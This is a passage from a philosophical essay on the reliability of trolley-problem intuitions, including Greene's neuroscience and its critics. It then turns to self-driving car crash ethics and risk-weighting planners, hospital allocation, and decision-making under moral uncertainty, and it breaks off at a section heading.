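More cases might favor one account over the others. The hospital gas case counts against double effect, and Kamm's case of a driver who can press a button to tip a man off a bridge counts against Foot's account. Kamm's principle gives the usual verdict on both and permits turning the trolley in Switch. But this favors her principle only if intuitions about the gas and button cases are about as clear as those about Transplant, and the evidence that they are comes mainly from philosophers reporting their own reactions.

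Whether academics rated turning the trolley in Switch as better or worse than neutral depended on the order of the cases. We would therefore have to know which rating to use before we could count Switch as evidence again, even if we gave it a reduced weight and used it only to decide between theories that are otherwise equally well supported.

Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, recommended seeking a *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which principles must also fit more general theories that we have some reason to accept apart from the judgments we are trying to explain. Kamm's idea that we may let one person take another's place in danger, but may not subordinate one person to others, might serve as such a theory. But it would need support from outside the trolley cases, or it would only restate our judgments about those cases.

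Even a perfect fit with our considered judgments would not show that a moral theory is true. Tersman compares such a theory to an entirely coherent account of someone's childhood based on memories that come from wishful thinking. Reflective equilibrium works only if our considered judgments deserve some trust to begin with, and some philosophers deny that they do.

### Greene's dual-process theory

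The best-known attack on these judgments, by the psychologist Joshua Greene, draws on brain scans. Greene argues that two kinds of mental process compete when we judge a dilemma. Emotional processes are fast and automatically push us towards or away from an act. What he calls "cognitive" processes are slower and more flexible, and do not in themselves push us either way. He thinks that emotion produces typically deontological judgments, such as that we may not push the man, and that cognition produces typically consequentialist ones, such as that we may turn the trolley. This reverses the usual picture, in which moral rules come from reason and concern for welfare comes from feeling.

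*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) describes how Greene and his colleagues tested the theory. In 2001, they scanned the brains of two groups of nine people, using blood oxygen as a sign of which parts were active. Each person read about 20 "personal" moral dilemmas, 20 "impersonal" ones and 20 questions with no moral content, such as which way to steer a turnip harvester. They had up to 46 seconds to read each one and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". A later experiment added 32 people.

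The researchers called a dilemma personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, other than by deflecting an existing threat. They summed this up as "me hurt you". They classed footbridge as personal and the standard trolley case as impersonal, though their version of it put the reader at the controls of the trolley, like Foot's driver, rather than beside the track.

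Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that researchers link with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and, in the larger data set, the amygdala. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in regions linked with reasoning and working memory. Greene also predicted that people who approved of pushing would take longer to answer, because they had to override an emotion. People did seem to take longer to approve, averaging 6.8 seconds to answer "appropriate" to a personal dilemma and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate".

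The response times were misleading because some of the personal dilemmas were easy. In one, participants judged whether an architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building. Almost everyone quickly said no, which lowered the average time for "inappropriate" answers. When Greene's group left such cases out, they found no reliable difference. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the 2001 data and concluded that it contradicted the prediction.

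The way the researchers sorted the dilemmas was also a problem. Swinging Kamm's turntable creates a new threat that kills a particular person, so it counts as personal under Greene's "me hurt you" test, yet Kamm judges it permissible, which is the consequentialist verdict. Greene has accepted that the test does not work. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas, a majority found a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones. The scans may therefore have compared responses to harm at close quarters with responses to other kinds of problem, rather than deontological judgments with consequentialist ones.

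Other results are mixed. One region linked with emotion, the posterior cingulate, was more active when people gave *consequentialist* answers to personal dilemmas. Patients with damage to a different emotional region approved of more of the harmful acts in these dilemmas than other people did, as the theory predicts. But critics noted that the damage also included an area linked with reasoning. A distracting mental task slowed people's consequentialist answers but did not make them less common.

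Greene and his colleagues later proposed that people object when an agent intentionally harms someone with the force of his own muscles. They also found that participants who were not sure that killing the one person would save the five were more likely to call the killing wrong. These participants had evidently not accepted the facts of the story, so they were judging a different case. Berker nevertheless thinks something like the dual-process theory may well be true.

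### Does the explanation discredit the intuition?

Singer argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that findings like Greene's should make us distrust our ordinary moral intuitions. For most of our history, people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and we evolved quick emotional responses to such violence. Killing by throwing a railway switch has been possible only for the last century or two, so it arouses no such response.

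Berker thinks that several versions of this argument fail. An intuition that comes from emotion isn't necessarily unreliable, because emotions may help us notice what matters morally. We can't dismiss it as a crude mental shortcut unless we already know the right answers that it misses. An evolutionary origin doesn't discredit it either, because evolution also gave us the abilities we use to weigh costs and benefits and to do mathematics.

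He thinks that Greene and Singer's best argument is about what our intuitions respond to.

1. Deontological intuitions, such as the one against pushing, respond to whether a harm is up close and personal.
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
3. So these intuitions respond to something that makes no moral difference, and we should not trust them.

Berker's main reply is that the second premise is itself a moral intuition. Greene and Singer both accept that brain scans could not establish it. The argument is just as good without any mention of emotion or the brain, so the neuroscience contributes nothing to it. A deontologist can argue in the same way that consequentialist intuitions are unreliable because they ignore the fact that each person has only one life to lose, so we still have to compare intuitions about what matters.

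He also doubts the first premise. The turntable case shows that "up close and personal" does not describe what separates the cases, and a more accurate description might not sound morally irrelevant. It is much easier to deny that physical contact matters than to deny that creating a new threat differs morally from redirecting an existing one.

Greene wrote notes in reply to Berker and returned to the subject in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He could argue that experiments help support the first premise, even if brain scans do not. People may not realize how much their verdict depends on the push, and once they find out, they may agree that it should not. This version of the argument seems reasonable, but it rejects one intuition in favor of another that we trust more, as we also do in reflective equilibrium.

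Even if pushing is morally irrelevant, that may not discredit the whole difference between people's judgments of Switch and Footbridge. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's survey, the average rating of Drop, which replaces the push with a trapdoor, fell halfway between those of the other two cases. Without the push, people still judged it worse to use a man's body to stop a trolley than to turn the trolley towards him, and we need another argument to dismiss that judgment.

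Tersman thinks Singer confuses two kinds of explanation. Evolution may explain why people *believe* that pushing is wrong, but a moral theory is meant to explain why it *is* wrong. Even if the evolutionary cause of the belief has no moral significance, the two acts may still differ morally.

He sees a better version of the argument in a Swedish murder trial. The widow of Prime Minister Olof Palme picked Christer Pettersson out of a line-up, but someone had told her beforehand that the suspect was an alcoholic, and Pettersson was the only man there who looked like one. She might have chosen him whether or not he was guilty, so the appeal court did not consider her testimony reliable. Similarly, if we would feel that pushing is wrong whether or not it is, the feeling is not evidence that it is wrong.

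But we can treat Singer's own principles the same way. He relies on Sidgwick's axiom that any one person's good is as important as any other's. Tersman points out that Christianity taught concern for all people regardless of tribe or class, and that Singer himself cites Christian influence to discredit common views about suicide. Another possible explanation is that, because we evolved to dislike our own pain, a habit of looking for consistency leads us to say that everyone's pain matters equally, whether or not this is true.

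So if the argument works against the Footbridge intuition, it probably works against utilitarianism too. Tersman says that to block the argument, we would need to explain how moral facts affect our moral beliefs, as physics explains how an object's color affects what we see. He doubts that anyone can. But the lack of such an explanation is a reason to doubt every moral claim, whether or not people waver about it.

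### Are principles any steadier?

In 1974 Singer suggested that it might be best to forget our particular moral judgments and start again from something close to self-evident axioms. Unger also distrusts intuitions about cases, partly because adding options to a case can change them. If we reject these intuitions because they are unstable, we should also check whether the principles that would replace them are stable.

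Intuitions about principles are not obviously more stable than intuitions about cases. Non-philosophers' willingness to endorse double effect depended on which case they had just read, and answers to questionnaires about general moral statements are about as stable over time as answers to sacrificial dilemmas. We can't infer that Sidgwick's axiom is equally unstable, because these studies did not test it. But principles can seem clearer than they are when we haven't thought about what they imply. Many people would agree that we should do whatever has the best results until they hear about the surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

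Singer denies that he has to discard every intuition. He distinguishes ordinary intuitions from "rational" ones like Sidgwick's axiom, which he thinks come from reasoning. Tersman answers that reasoning does not make a belief reliable if it starts from unreliable beliefs. For example, a clever person who believes in angels can reason about how many could dance on the head of a needle.

Singer also objects that reflective equilibrium either protects our common intuitions too much or, if it lets us reject all of them, becomes "close to vacuous". Tersman thinks the method can accommodate Greene's findings quite easily. If a certain kind of emotional response distorts judgment, judgments that depend on it are not considered judgments and we can leave them out. The method would still have content, because it makes a disputed claim about how to justify moral beliefs. Particularists, for example,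 deny that we need general principles at all. Sandberg (2011) also defends the method against Singer, partly by examining how Singer himself argues in *Practical Ethics*.

Edouard Machery recommends that we suspend judgment about philosophical cases, so he does not have to defend principles. In 2017 he argued that people's verdicts vary too much with culture and presentation to be trustworthy. His position is more consistent than rejecting cases while trusting axioms, but he accepts that it would leave us unable to answer many important philosophical questions. Whether we have to accept that serious loss depends on how unreliable people's verdicts are.

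### How much can one answer tell us?

A simple model helps to put a number on this. Assume that each person has a standing view about a dilemma and that, each time we ask, there is a probability *e* that they give the opposite answer by mistake. Assume also that a mistake on one occasion does not affect the chance of a mistake on another. People reverse themselves if they make a mistake the first time but not the second, or the second time but not the first. Each of these has a probability of e(1 − e), so:

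chance of a reversal = 2e(1 − e)

When researchers asked people about the same sacrificial dilemmas a week apart, 14 percent of the verdicts reversed. Setting 2e(1 − e) equal to 0.14 gives an *e* of about 0.076, or 7.6 percent. (The equation also has a solution at 92.4 percent, but that would mean people nearly always say the opposite of what they think.)

On this model, a single answer matches the person's own view about 92 percent of the time. If we had no idea what someone thought and she said yes, the odds that yes was her real view would be about twelve to one. If we asked three times and took the majority answer, we would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. The error rate *e* ranges from about 4 percent for the most stable dilemma to 11 percent for the least stable.

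These estimates may be too favorable. The 14 percent leaves out people who moved to "neither" (6 percent) or away from it (5 percent), and counting them as reversals would raise *e* to about 15 percent. People who remembered their first answers may have repeated them. Each person also saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so the order could have influenced an answer in both sessions without producing a reversal.

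In the same model, *e* is much higher for disputed cases than for clear ones. On the disputed kidney pairs, people chose their usual patient about 86 percent of the time, so *e* was 14 percent or more. On the agreed pairs, *e* was about 1 percent or less.

### Why consistency is not enough

The model estimates how well an answer reveals what a person thinks, but that person may be consistently wrong. Whole societies accepted slavery for centuries, and asking their members about it twice would not have exposed the mistake.

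If a question has a right answer, the reversal rate sets a minimum on the share of answers that are wrong, but no maximum. Someone who gives two opposite answers is wrong at least once, so a reversal rate of 14 percent means that at least 7 percent of all the answers are wrong. Disagreement between people can imply far more error. If there was one right answer about the pair of kidney patients that split people 53 to 47, at least 47 percent of the answers were wrong.

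Disagreement alone doesn't show who is mistaken, though. Kauppinen notes that an American liberal who believes in climate change might not believe in it if she were a conservative, and that this alone is no reason for her to doubt it. She may have good reason to think the other side has judged the evidence badly. Someone who disagrees with her own answer from last week has no such reason to think she judged badly then, unless she was tired, say, or has since heard a better argument.

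The assumption that everyone has a standing view may also be false. People who reversed a verdict between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change again by the third. This would happen if some of them had no view and were answering almost at random. It would also happen if the model were right, because someone who made a mistake in the second session would usually return to her real view in the third. The model predicts that half of those who reversed once will reverse again, compared with about 8 percent of everyone else.

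Suppose instead that 28 percent of people toss a coin every time and the others never make a mistake. The reversal rate would still be 14 percent. As before, half of those who reversed once would reverse a second time, compared with about 8 percent of everyone else. We therefore can't tell from three sessions which population we are dealing with. If everyone has a view and sometimes misstates it, each answer is good evidence of what that person thinks, but if 28 percent are tossing coins, more than a quarter of the answers are no evidence of what anyone thinks.

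More sessions would help distinguish settled views from random answers, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would give the same answer in at least nine of ten sessions only about 2 percent of the time. Probably some people have settled views, some have none, and some are still making up their minds.

### Does the doubt spread to clear cases?

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks framing effects give us reason to assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general. In an experiment that Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill published in 1996, people on average slightly disagreed with throwing the switch when the question mentioned the one person's death, but slightly agreed when it mentioned saving the five.

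Bedke replies that the participants rated how strongly they agreed with an action, and people may reliably approve of something even if the strength of their approval varies. This is fair for many of the experiments, but here the average rating moved from disagreement to agreement. His better reply is that we can't generalize from the cases that show these effects to all moral intuitions. Someone who can't tell by eye which of two similar lines is longer can still tell that a lamppost is taller than a pencil.

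The evidence supports him. The same people who wavered over the disputed kidney patients were almost perfectly consistent about the agreed ones, and the order in which cases are presented affects judgments of Switch more than judgments of Footbridge. So instability should make us less confident in our judgments of Switch and the disputed patients, but not much less confident in our judgment of Transplant. To cast doubt on that judgment, a critic would need to show that something distorts people's view of the surgeon in the same way every time. Singer tries to show this about violence at close quarters, but his evolutionary argument does not depend on instability.

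Someone who loses confidence in the verdict about Switch should also be careful about using it to reject theories. Thomson's 1985 argument against Foot depends on the verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley. If that verdict is shaky, so is her argument, and Foot's account becomes more plausible, although Kamm's case of the driver and the button still counts against it.

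## Do automated systems face choices like these?

The doubts about Switch matter to engineers only if machines face similar choices. Around 2015, newspapers and researchers began to say that self-driving cars soon would. In a typical example, a person suddenly appears in front of a car about to enter a tunnel, and the car can either hit her or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Several philosophers replied that such cases mislead the people who design cars. Keeling (2019) tried to answer their objections in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*.

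### Could a car have to choose whom to kill?

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) points out that the tunnel case requires a car that cannot avoid a crash but can still choose whom to harm, a combination he suspects is rare. A car whose systems have failed cannot choose. A working car moving slowly can, but hitting the wall would probably only injure its passenger, so the choice is not between one life and another. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car would probably have too little control to avoid the pedestrian. Himmelreich offers this only as a worry, because it depends on facts about engineering. He does not think designers can ignore a case just because it is rare, since with enough driving it will happen and the car will respond in some way.

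Rebecca Davnall goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), arguing from the physics of moving vehicles that the best response to all such cases is an emergency stop. A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 fits her argument. A child ran into the road in front of a Waymo self-driving car. Semafor reported that, according to Waymo, the car slowed from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, recorded minor injuries. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the car had to choose between the child and anyone else.

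Braking can put other people at risk, though. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked and changed lanes when a dog entered the road. Another vehicle then hit it from behind. In Palo Alto, a Waymo stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who then rode into its side.

Keeling thinks trolley cases are relevant even if no car will ever face one. We can learn a good deal about real gases from the ideal gas law, even though it describes a gas that doesn't exist, one whose particles take up no space. He thinks trolley cases similarly show how one feature of an act affects whether it is permissible. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let him hit them, or accelerate into him, which would kill him but save the crowd. If only minimizing harm mattered, the car would have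 to kill him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, so designers should not program cars only to minimize harm.

The comparison with gases is imperfect because physicists can measure real gases to confirm that the ideal gas law is nearly right, whereas we cannot independently measure how well a verdict about an imaginary motorcyclist carries over to a real road. Still, a designer who proposes that only harm matters is making a claim about every case, so a firm contrary verdict about one imaginary case is enough to cast doubt on it.

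### Uncertainty and blame

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, restates two objections that he and Jilles Smids published in 2016. The first is that we know what each act will do in the trolley cases, while the designers of a car have only estimates of how likely a crash is and how bad it would be. The second is that we ignore blame in the trolley cases. Students often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the man off the bridge, and their teachers tell them to set the question aside, but nobody can do that after a real crash. Kamm and Kauppinen both add that the people on the tracks are equally innocent, whereas in traffic someone who drove recklessly may have to bear more of the risk.

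Keeling replies that these omissions only show that trolley cases don't provide the whole answer. If it matters whether a car kills someone or lets him die, it still matters when blame is relevant too. His reply about uncertainty uses the standard theory of decisions under risk:

expected value of an act = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of probability × value

We can't learn the probabilities of outcomes from trolley cases, but the cases help us decide how to value those outcomes. For example, we can give a lower value to an outcome in which the car kills a pedestrian than to one in which it fails to save him. Keeling argues that we can't calculate an expected value until we have decided what is valuable.

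This reply works well for utilitarians and less well for people who believe in side constraints. If a man's right not to be killed outweighs five lives, it may also rule out exposing him to a one in a million risk of death. If it does, nobody may drive. If we instead give violations of the right a large negative weight and multiply that weight by the probability of death, the right is no longer a side constraint. Himmelreich quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who concluded that none of the principles from the trolley literature "can handle the problem of garden-variety risk".

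### What the cases are for

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suit programs that follow explicit rules, while engineers increasingly use neural networks, which learn from examples. Keeling accepts that this is decisive against using the cases as some philosophers have, to design algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permissible acts. Derek Leben's algorithm, for example, compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the act that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. A real car would not know these chances. But Keeling thinks philosophers can explain what makes an act right without supplying the procedure a car should follow, and leave engineers to build a car that acts accordingly.

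In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) criticizes researchers who use dilemmas as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing programs. They typically survey people about a set of dilemmas, such as those in the Moral Machine project, and score a program by how often it matches the majority. LaCroix points out that this measures agreement with the people surveyed, not whether the program acts ethically. He thinks the dilemmas philosophers use to study what affects our intuitions have no right answer "by design", so using them to grade a machine is a category mistake.

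LaCroix is right about what the benchmark measures. But a difficult case can still have a right answer, and some of the philosophers' cases, such as Transplant, are not difficult. Keeling could accept most of this criticism, since he uses the cases to test principles rather than cars.

Himmelreich's remaining objection is that people disagree deeply about trolley cases, so a society that has to live with self-driving cars needs a political compromise instead of a moral theory. Keeling agrees that the public must accept the rules, but thinks acceptance is not enough, because the public might accept immoral rules. He also notes that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and are still widely accepted. That comparison supports his view less well in morally unclear cases, because almost everyone already agreed that murder is wrong.

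### Small risks, repeated many times

Himmelreich thinks ordinary driving raises harder ethical questions than crashes do. A human driver decides by feel how much to slow down before a crosswalk with a poor view, and one driver's habits make little difference overall. When a company programs thousands of cars to approach every crosswalk the same way, a small change in the programming can affect how many people die. Car designers made choices like this before cars drove themselves. One example is the bull bar, a metal frame that protects the front of a vehicle and can make a collision worse for a pedestrian. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) mention it in the title of their paper, *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*.

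A self-driving car can trade some lives for others without ever choosing a victim. In an invented example, an empty car has to pass between a cyclist and an oncoming driver. If it stays close to the cyclist, the cyclist's risk of death is 4 in 100 million and the driver's is 1 in 100 million. Moving away from the cyclist cuts the cyclist's risk to 2 in 100 million and raises the driver's to 1.5 in 100 million. The car could also move even further away.

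| Position of the car | Cyclist's risk (per 100 million passes) | Driver's risk (per 100 million passes) | Expected deaths per billion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 4 | 1 | 40 cyclists, 10 drivers |
| Further away | 2 | 1.5 | 20 cyclists, 15 drivers |
| Furthest away | 1 | 2.2 | 10 cyclists, 22 drivers |

Over a billion passes, moving from the first position to the second saves about 20 cyclists but results in about 5 more driver deaths. On any one pass, almost certainly nobody dies. Even afterwards, nobody could tell which of the 15 drivers who died would have lived if the cars had kept closer to the cyclists.

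### Do the old distinctions still apply?

The distinction between means and side effects applies here, but it rarely forbids anything. Moving away from the cyclist would protect her just as well if nobody were coming the other way, so the extra risk to the oncoming driver is a side effect. The doctrine of double effect therefore allows the move if the benefit is large enough. Kamm's principle seems to allow it too, because the same movement takes the car away from one person and towards the other, as in Switch. The distinction would matter if a car could make one person safer by using another as a shield, or by hitting the skidding motorcyclist.

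The distinction between doing and allowing is harder to apply. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a self-driving car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if this would put others at risk, even if we should divert the trolley in Switch. The rule is clear when a car is heading straight for someone, but in the example it depends on which position counts as the car's normal path. Rails determine where a trolley will go if nobody acts, whereas a car's designers have to choose its normal path. If the car normally keeps close to the cyclist, moving over imposes a risk on the driver, but if it normally keeps further away, moving closer imposes a risk on the cyclist.

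It seems more accurate to say that the car endangers both people whatever it does. It is then like Foot's tram driver and should do the least injury it can. The distinction matters again when the danger comes from elsewhere, as with the motorcyclist, whom the car can leave alone.

These principles help us decide whether the car may move over, but not how far. The furthest position leads to the fewest deaths, 32 instead of 35. Someone who agrees with Taurek that we should not add up different people's losses might prefer the middle position, where the person in most danger faces a risk of 2 in 100 million rather than 2.2. People's interests also differ. Someone who cycles and drives along the road equally often is safest if cars keep furthest from cyclists, while someone who only drives is safest if cars keep close to them.

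### A program that weighs the risks

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a program that makes such choices explicitly. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user. It rules out any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. It then assigns each remaining path a penalty, chooses the path with the lowest penalty, and repeats the process a moment later.

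The program defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimates harm from facts such as the speed and mass of the vehicles, the angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores age and gender, partly for legal reasons. In normal driving the cost also includes delay and discomfort, but the part that concerns risk is:

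risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference in risk + w₃ × worst possible harm − w₁ × discount for responsibility

The first term favors the path with the lowest total risk. The second favors spreading risk equally, and the third avoids the most serious possible injury, however unlikely. The discount gives less weight, but never zero, to the risk to people who helped create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The program can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from someone who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

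The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine what happens when these aims conflict. In the invented example, nobody is to blame and every position could lead to a death, so only the first two terms affect the choice. In deaths per 100 million passes, the middle position has an average risk of 1.75 and a difference of 0.5 between the two groups, while the furthest position has 1.6 and 1.2. With equal weights, the weighted total is 2.25 for the middle position and 2.8 for the furthest, so the car takes the middle one, which has the lower total. It would take the furthest only if average risk had more than about 4.7 times the weight of equality. The weights therefore determine whether three more people die per billion passes so that the two groups face more similar risks, and few people have any intuition about whether that number should be three or six.

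Equal weights can also favor a position that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Suppose another position leaves the cyclist's risk at 2 and raises the driver's from 1.5 to 2. The risk cost falls from 2.25 to 2 because the two risks are now equal. With two road users, designers can prevent this by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the program in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, using equal weights and leaving out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared it with a selfish program that minimized only the car's own risk. The highest risks to the car were similar under both programs, but the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were lower under the ethical one. The accidents that occurred did about as much harm to other road users under both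 programs, though there were few to compare. The researchers did not propose final weights or a maximum acceptable risk, which they think should come from a social consensus. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a different planner that can switch between road users' points of view when minimizing risk.

### What companies and regulators have said

Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 171 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, with 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also publishes separate figures for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. These totals can show that a group is safer than it would be among human drivers, but not whether a different way of driving would have moved some of the remaining risk from that group to another.

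In 2025 an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death. Streetsblog USA's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) took her answer to mean that she was ready to pull the lever, and asked why we don't instead aim for a future in which nobody dies. That is a good question about roads and speed limits, but as long as some risk remains, someone has to decide how to distribute it.

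After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) said the company had contacted the federal road safety regulator the same day and would cooperate with its investigation. The regulator opened a preliminary evaluation, and the NTSB began looking for the probable cause so it could recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. Neither investigation required anyone to say whom a car should protect when it cannot protect everyone. An earlier United Nations framework for automated vehicles, which Geisslinger and colleagues quote, says these vehicles must not cause "any non-tolerable risk", but it does not specify how much risk is tolerable or for whom.

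### Kidneys and intensive-care beds

In allocating kidneys and intensive-care beds, hospitals routinely make the one-for-one choices that cars may never face. Admitting one patient to the last bed means refusing another. The shortage makes a loss unavoidable but leaves the staff in full control of who suffers it, so Himmelreich's doubt about cars does not apply. The staff also have more time to decide than a car does, and can follow a rule written in advance.

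Doctors can still only estimate how long a kidney will last or whether a patient would survive without intensive care, so a rule for ranking patients distributes chances, much as a car's position on the road does. Giving more weight to the years of life a transplant would add shifts kidneys from older patients to younger ones. But when a hospital follows such a rule, it can usually identify the patient who lost out, because he was next on the list. That patient can ask for a reason. None of the 15 dead drivers' families could do so with any confidence that a rule had made a difference.

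Allocating an available kidney or bed kills nobody, but taking a ventilator from a patient who is doing badly to give it to one with a better chance is more controversial. Some people regard this as killing the first patient, and others as ending a treatment he had no right to keep. A program that compared only the patients' chances of survival would treat moving a ventilator the same as assigning an unused one, so its designers would have taken a side in that dispute, perhaps without noticing.

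## How can one choose while the moral question stays open?

The people who write a hospital's rule for ventilators may know all the medical facts and still not know whether taking a ventilator away from a patient counts as killing him. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is correct. Patients will arrive before anyone settles the question, so the hospital needs a way to choose in the meantime.

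In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that we should handle moral uncertainty the way we handle uncertainty about facts, by considering how likely each view is and how much is at stake if it is true. In one of their examples, Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will survive at half of normal welfare, scored as 50. If Charlotte gets it, she will recover fully and score 100. If Susan splits it, each patient will score 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

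Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, because it scores 49 instead of 50 on the first and 98 instead of 100 on the second. But giving it all to one patient risks a serious wrong, and it seems reckless for Susan to do that when she can split it. MacAskill and colleagues call the strength of the reasons for an act its choiceworthiness. When we can compare these strengths across moral views, they recommend choosing the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

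expected choiceworthiness of an act = the sum, over all moral views, of credence in the view × value the view gives the act

A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. For Susan, splitting the drug scores 73.5, and giving it all to either patient scores 50.

### Working through Switch

Suppose the bystander in Switch is unsure between two views. View A counts only deaths, so turning the trolley is worth +4, for five people saved and one lost. View B counts killing someone as k times as bad as letting someone die, so turning is worth 5 − k. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both views. If p is the bystander's credence in View A:

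expected value of turning = 4p + (1 − p)(5 − k)

When p is 0.6, this comes to 4.4 − 0.4k, so he should turn the trolley only if k is below 11. If k is 15, he should let the five die even though he thinks View B is probably false.

Now suppose his credence, like people's ratings of Switch, depends on which case he has just read. For example, p might be 0.4 if he read Footbridge first and 0.7 if he did not.

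| How many times as bad killing is (k) | Value of turning if p = 0.4 | Value of turning if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| 10 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| 20 | −7.4 | −1.7 |

If k is 10, he should turn the trolley on one day and leave it alone on the other. The method was supposed to help people who can't settle on a verdict, but p is unstable too, and the method's answer changes with it. Averaging the two credences hardly helps, because at 0.55 turning comes out only 0.05 worse, and a tiny change in k would reverse the result. There is also little reason to think that people's estimates of k are more stable than their verdicts.

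With these credences, the order of the cases changes the answer only if k is between about 7.7 and 14.3. Someone who is sure that killing is at most six times as bad as letting die can therefore turn the trolley without first deciding whether View A is right.

### Comparing one view's values with another's

Both views in this example use the same unit, one death that the bystander allows, because they disagree only about killing. MacAskill and colleagues think that views which differ on a single issue are usually easy to compare. Whole moral theories are harder to compare. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, describes someone torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism who is deciding whether to push one person in front of a train to save five. To calculate an expected value, she has to know whether letting the five die is as bad on the utilitarian view as killing the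 one is on the Kantian view, and it is hard to see how she could find out.

The numbers assigned to a moral theory's options represent only the relative sizes of the differences between them, so we can double them all without changing any of the theory's verdicts. But doubling only View B's numbers in the example above would lower the value of turning at k = 10 and p = 0.7 from +1.3 to −0.2. Views A and B share a unit, so we can't rescale one without the other, but utilitarianism and Kantianism have no obvious shared unit.

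A theory can also decide the choice even when the chooser thinks it very unlikely to be true, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If someone is unsure whether total or average happiness matters, and counts one unit of each equally, she should adopt the policy unless she gives the total view less than about one chance in 12 billion. A similar problem arises in Switch. If View B treats killing as a million times as bad as letting die, a credence in it of just over four in a million is enough to forbid turning the trolley.

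Some philosophers would prevent it by rescaling every theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same size. In Switch, which has only two options, this removes k from the calculation, so the bystander should do whichever he thinks is more likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues object that rescaling can create disagreements where there were none. For example, two versions of utilitarianism should give 100 human lives the same value if they differ only in that one also counts animals. But if the options include a world with 100 humans and 800 animals, and each animal counts half as much as a human, rescaling makes the humans worth only a fifth as much on the version that counts animals as on the other.

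This objection seems good when theories have something in common. When they don't, MacAskill and colleagues themselves recommend a kind of rescaling based on how widely each theory's values are spread.

### Does moral uncertainty change what one ought to do?

Harman thinks the puzzle about comparisons is unimportant because moral uncertainty usually makes no difference to what we ought to do, though uncertainty about facts does. In one of her cases, a police officer has promised to practice her shooting but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. The officer should not shoot, because she might kill someone.

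In Harman's next case, the only uncertainty is moral. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the possible wrong is grave enough, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would require him to break his promise. Harman thinks Bob should teach her anyway, and that she could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew his reason.

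She argues more generally that if what we ought to do depends on our moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view acts as he should when he follows it, and we can't blame him. But she thinks we can blame such a person, for example a slaveholder who beats people because he is sure it is his duty.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that certainty alone does not excuse a person, and they would excuse only someone who, like Susan, had done her best to find out what was right. In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, Sepielli (2017) defends a version of moral uncertaintism that depends on the credences a person's evidence supports, rather than those the person actually has. He describes acting on the supported credences as one's "best try" at doing what one has objective reason to do.

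This answers the case of Bob if the speeches gave him no good reason to change his mind. It also affects the wavering bystander. Unless he learned something from the first case he read, his evidence supports the same credence whichever case came first, so he can't be entitled to both 0.4 and 0.7. But this doesn't settle which of those figures he should use, or whether he should use another. Harman's view helps him even less, since it implies that he should turn the trolley if turning is in fact right. She could answer that her view may be true even if he can't use it.

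### Following the likeliest view

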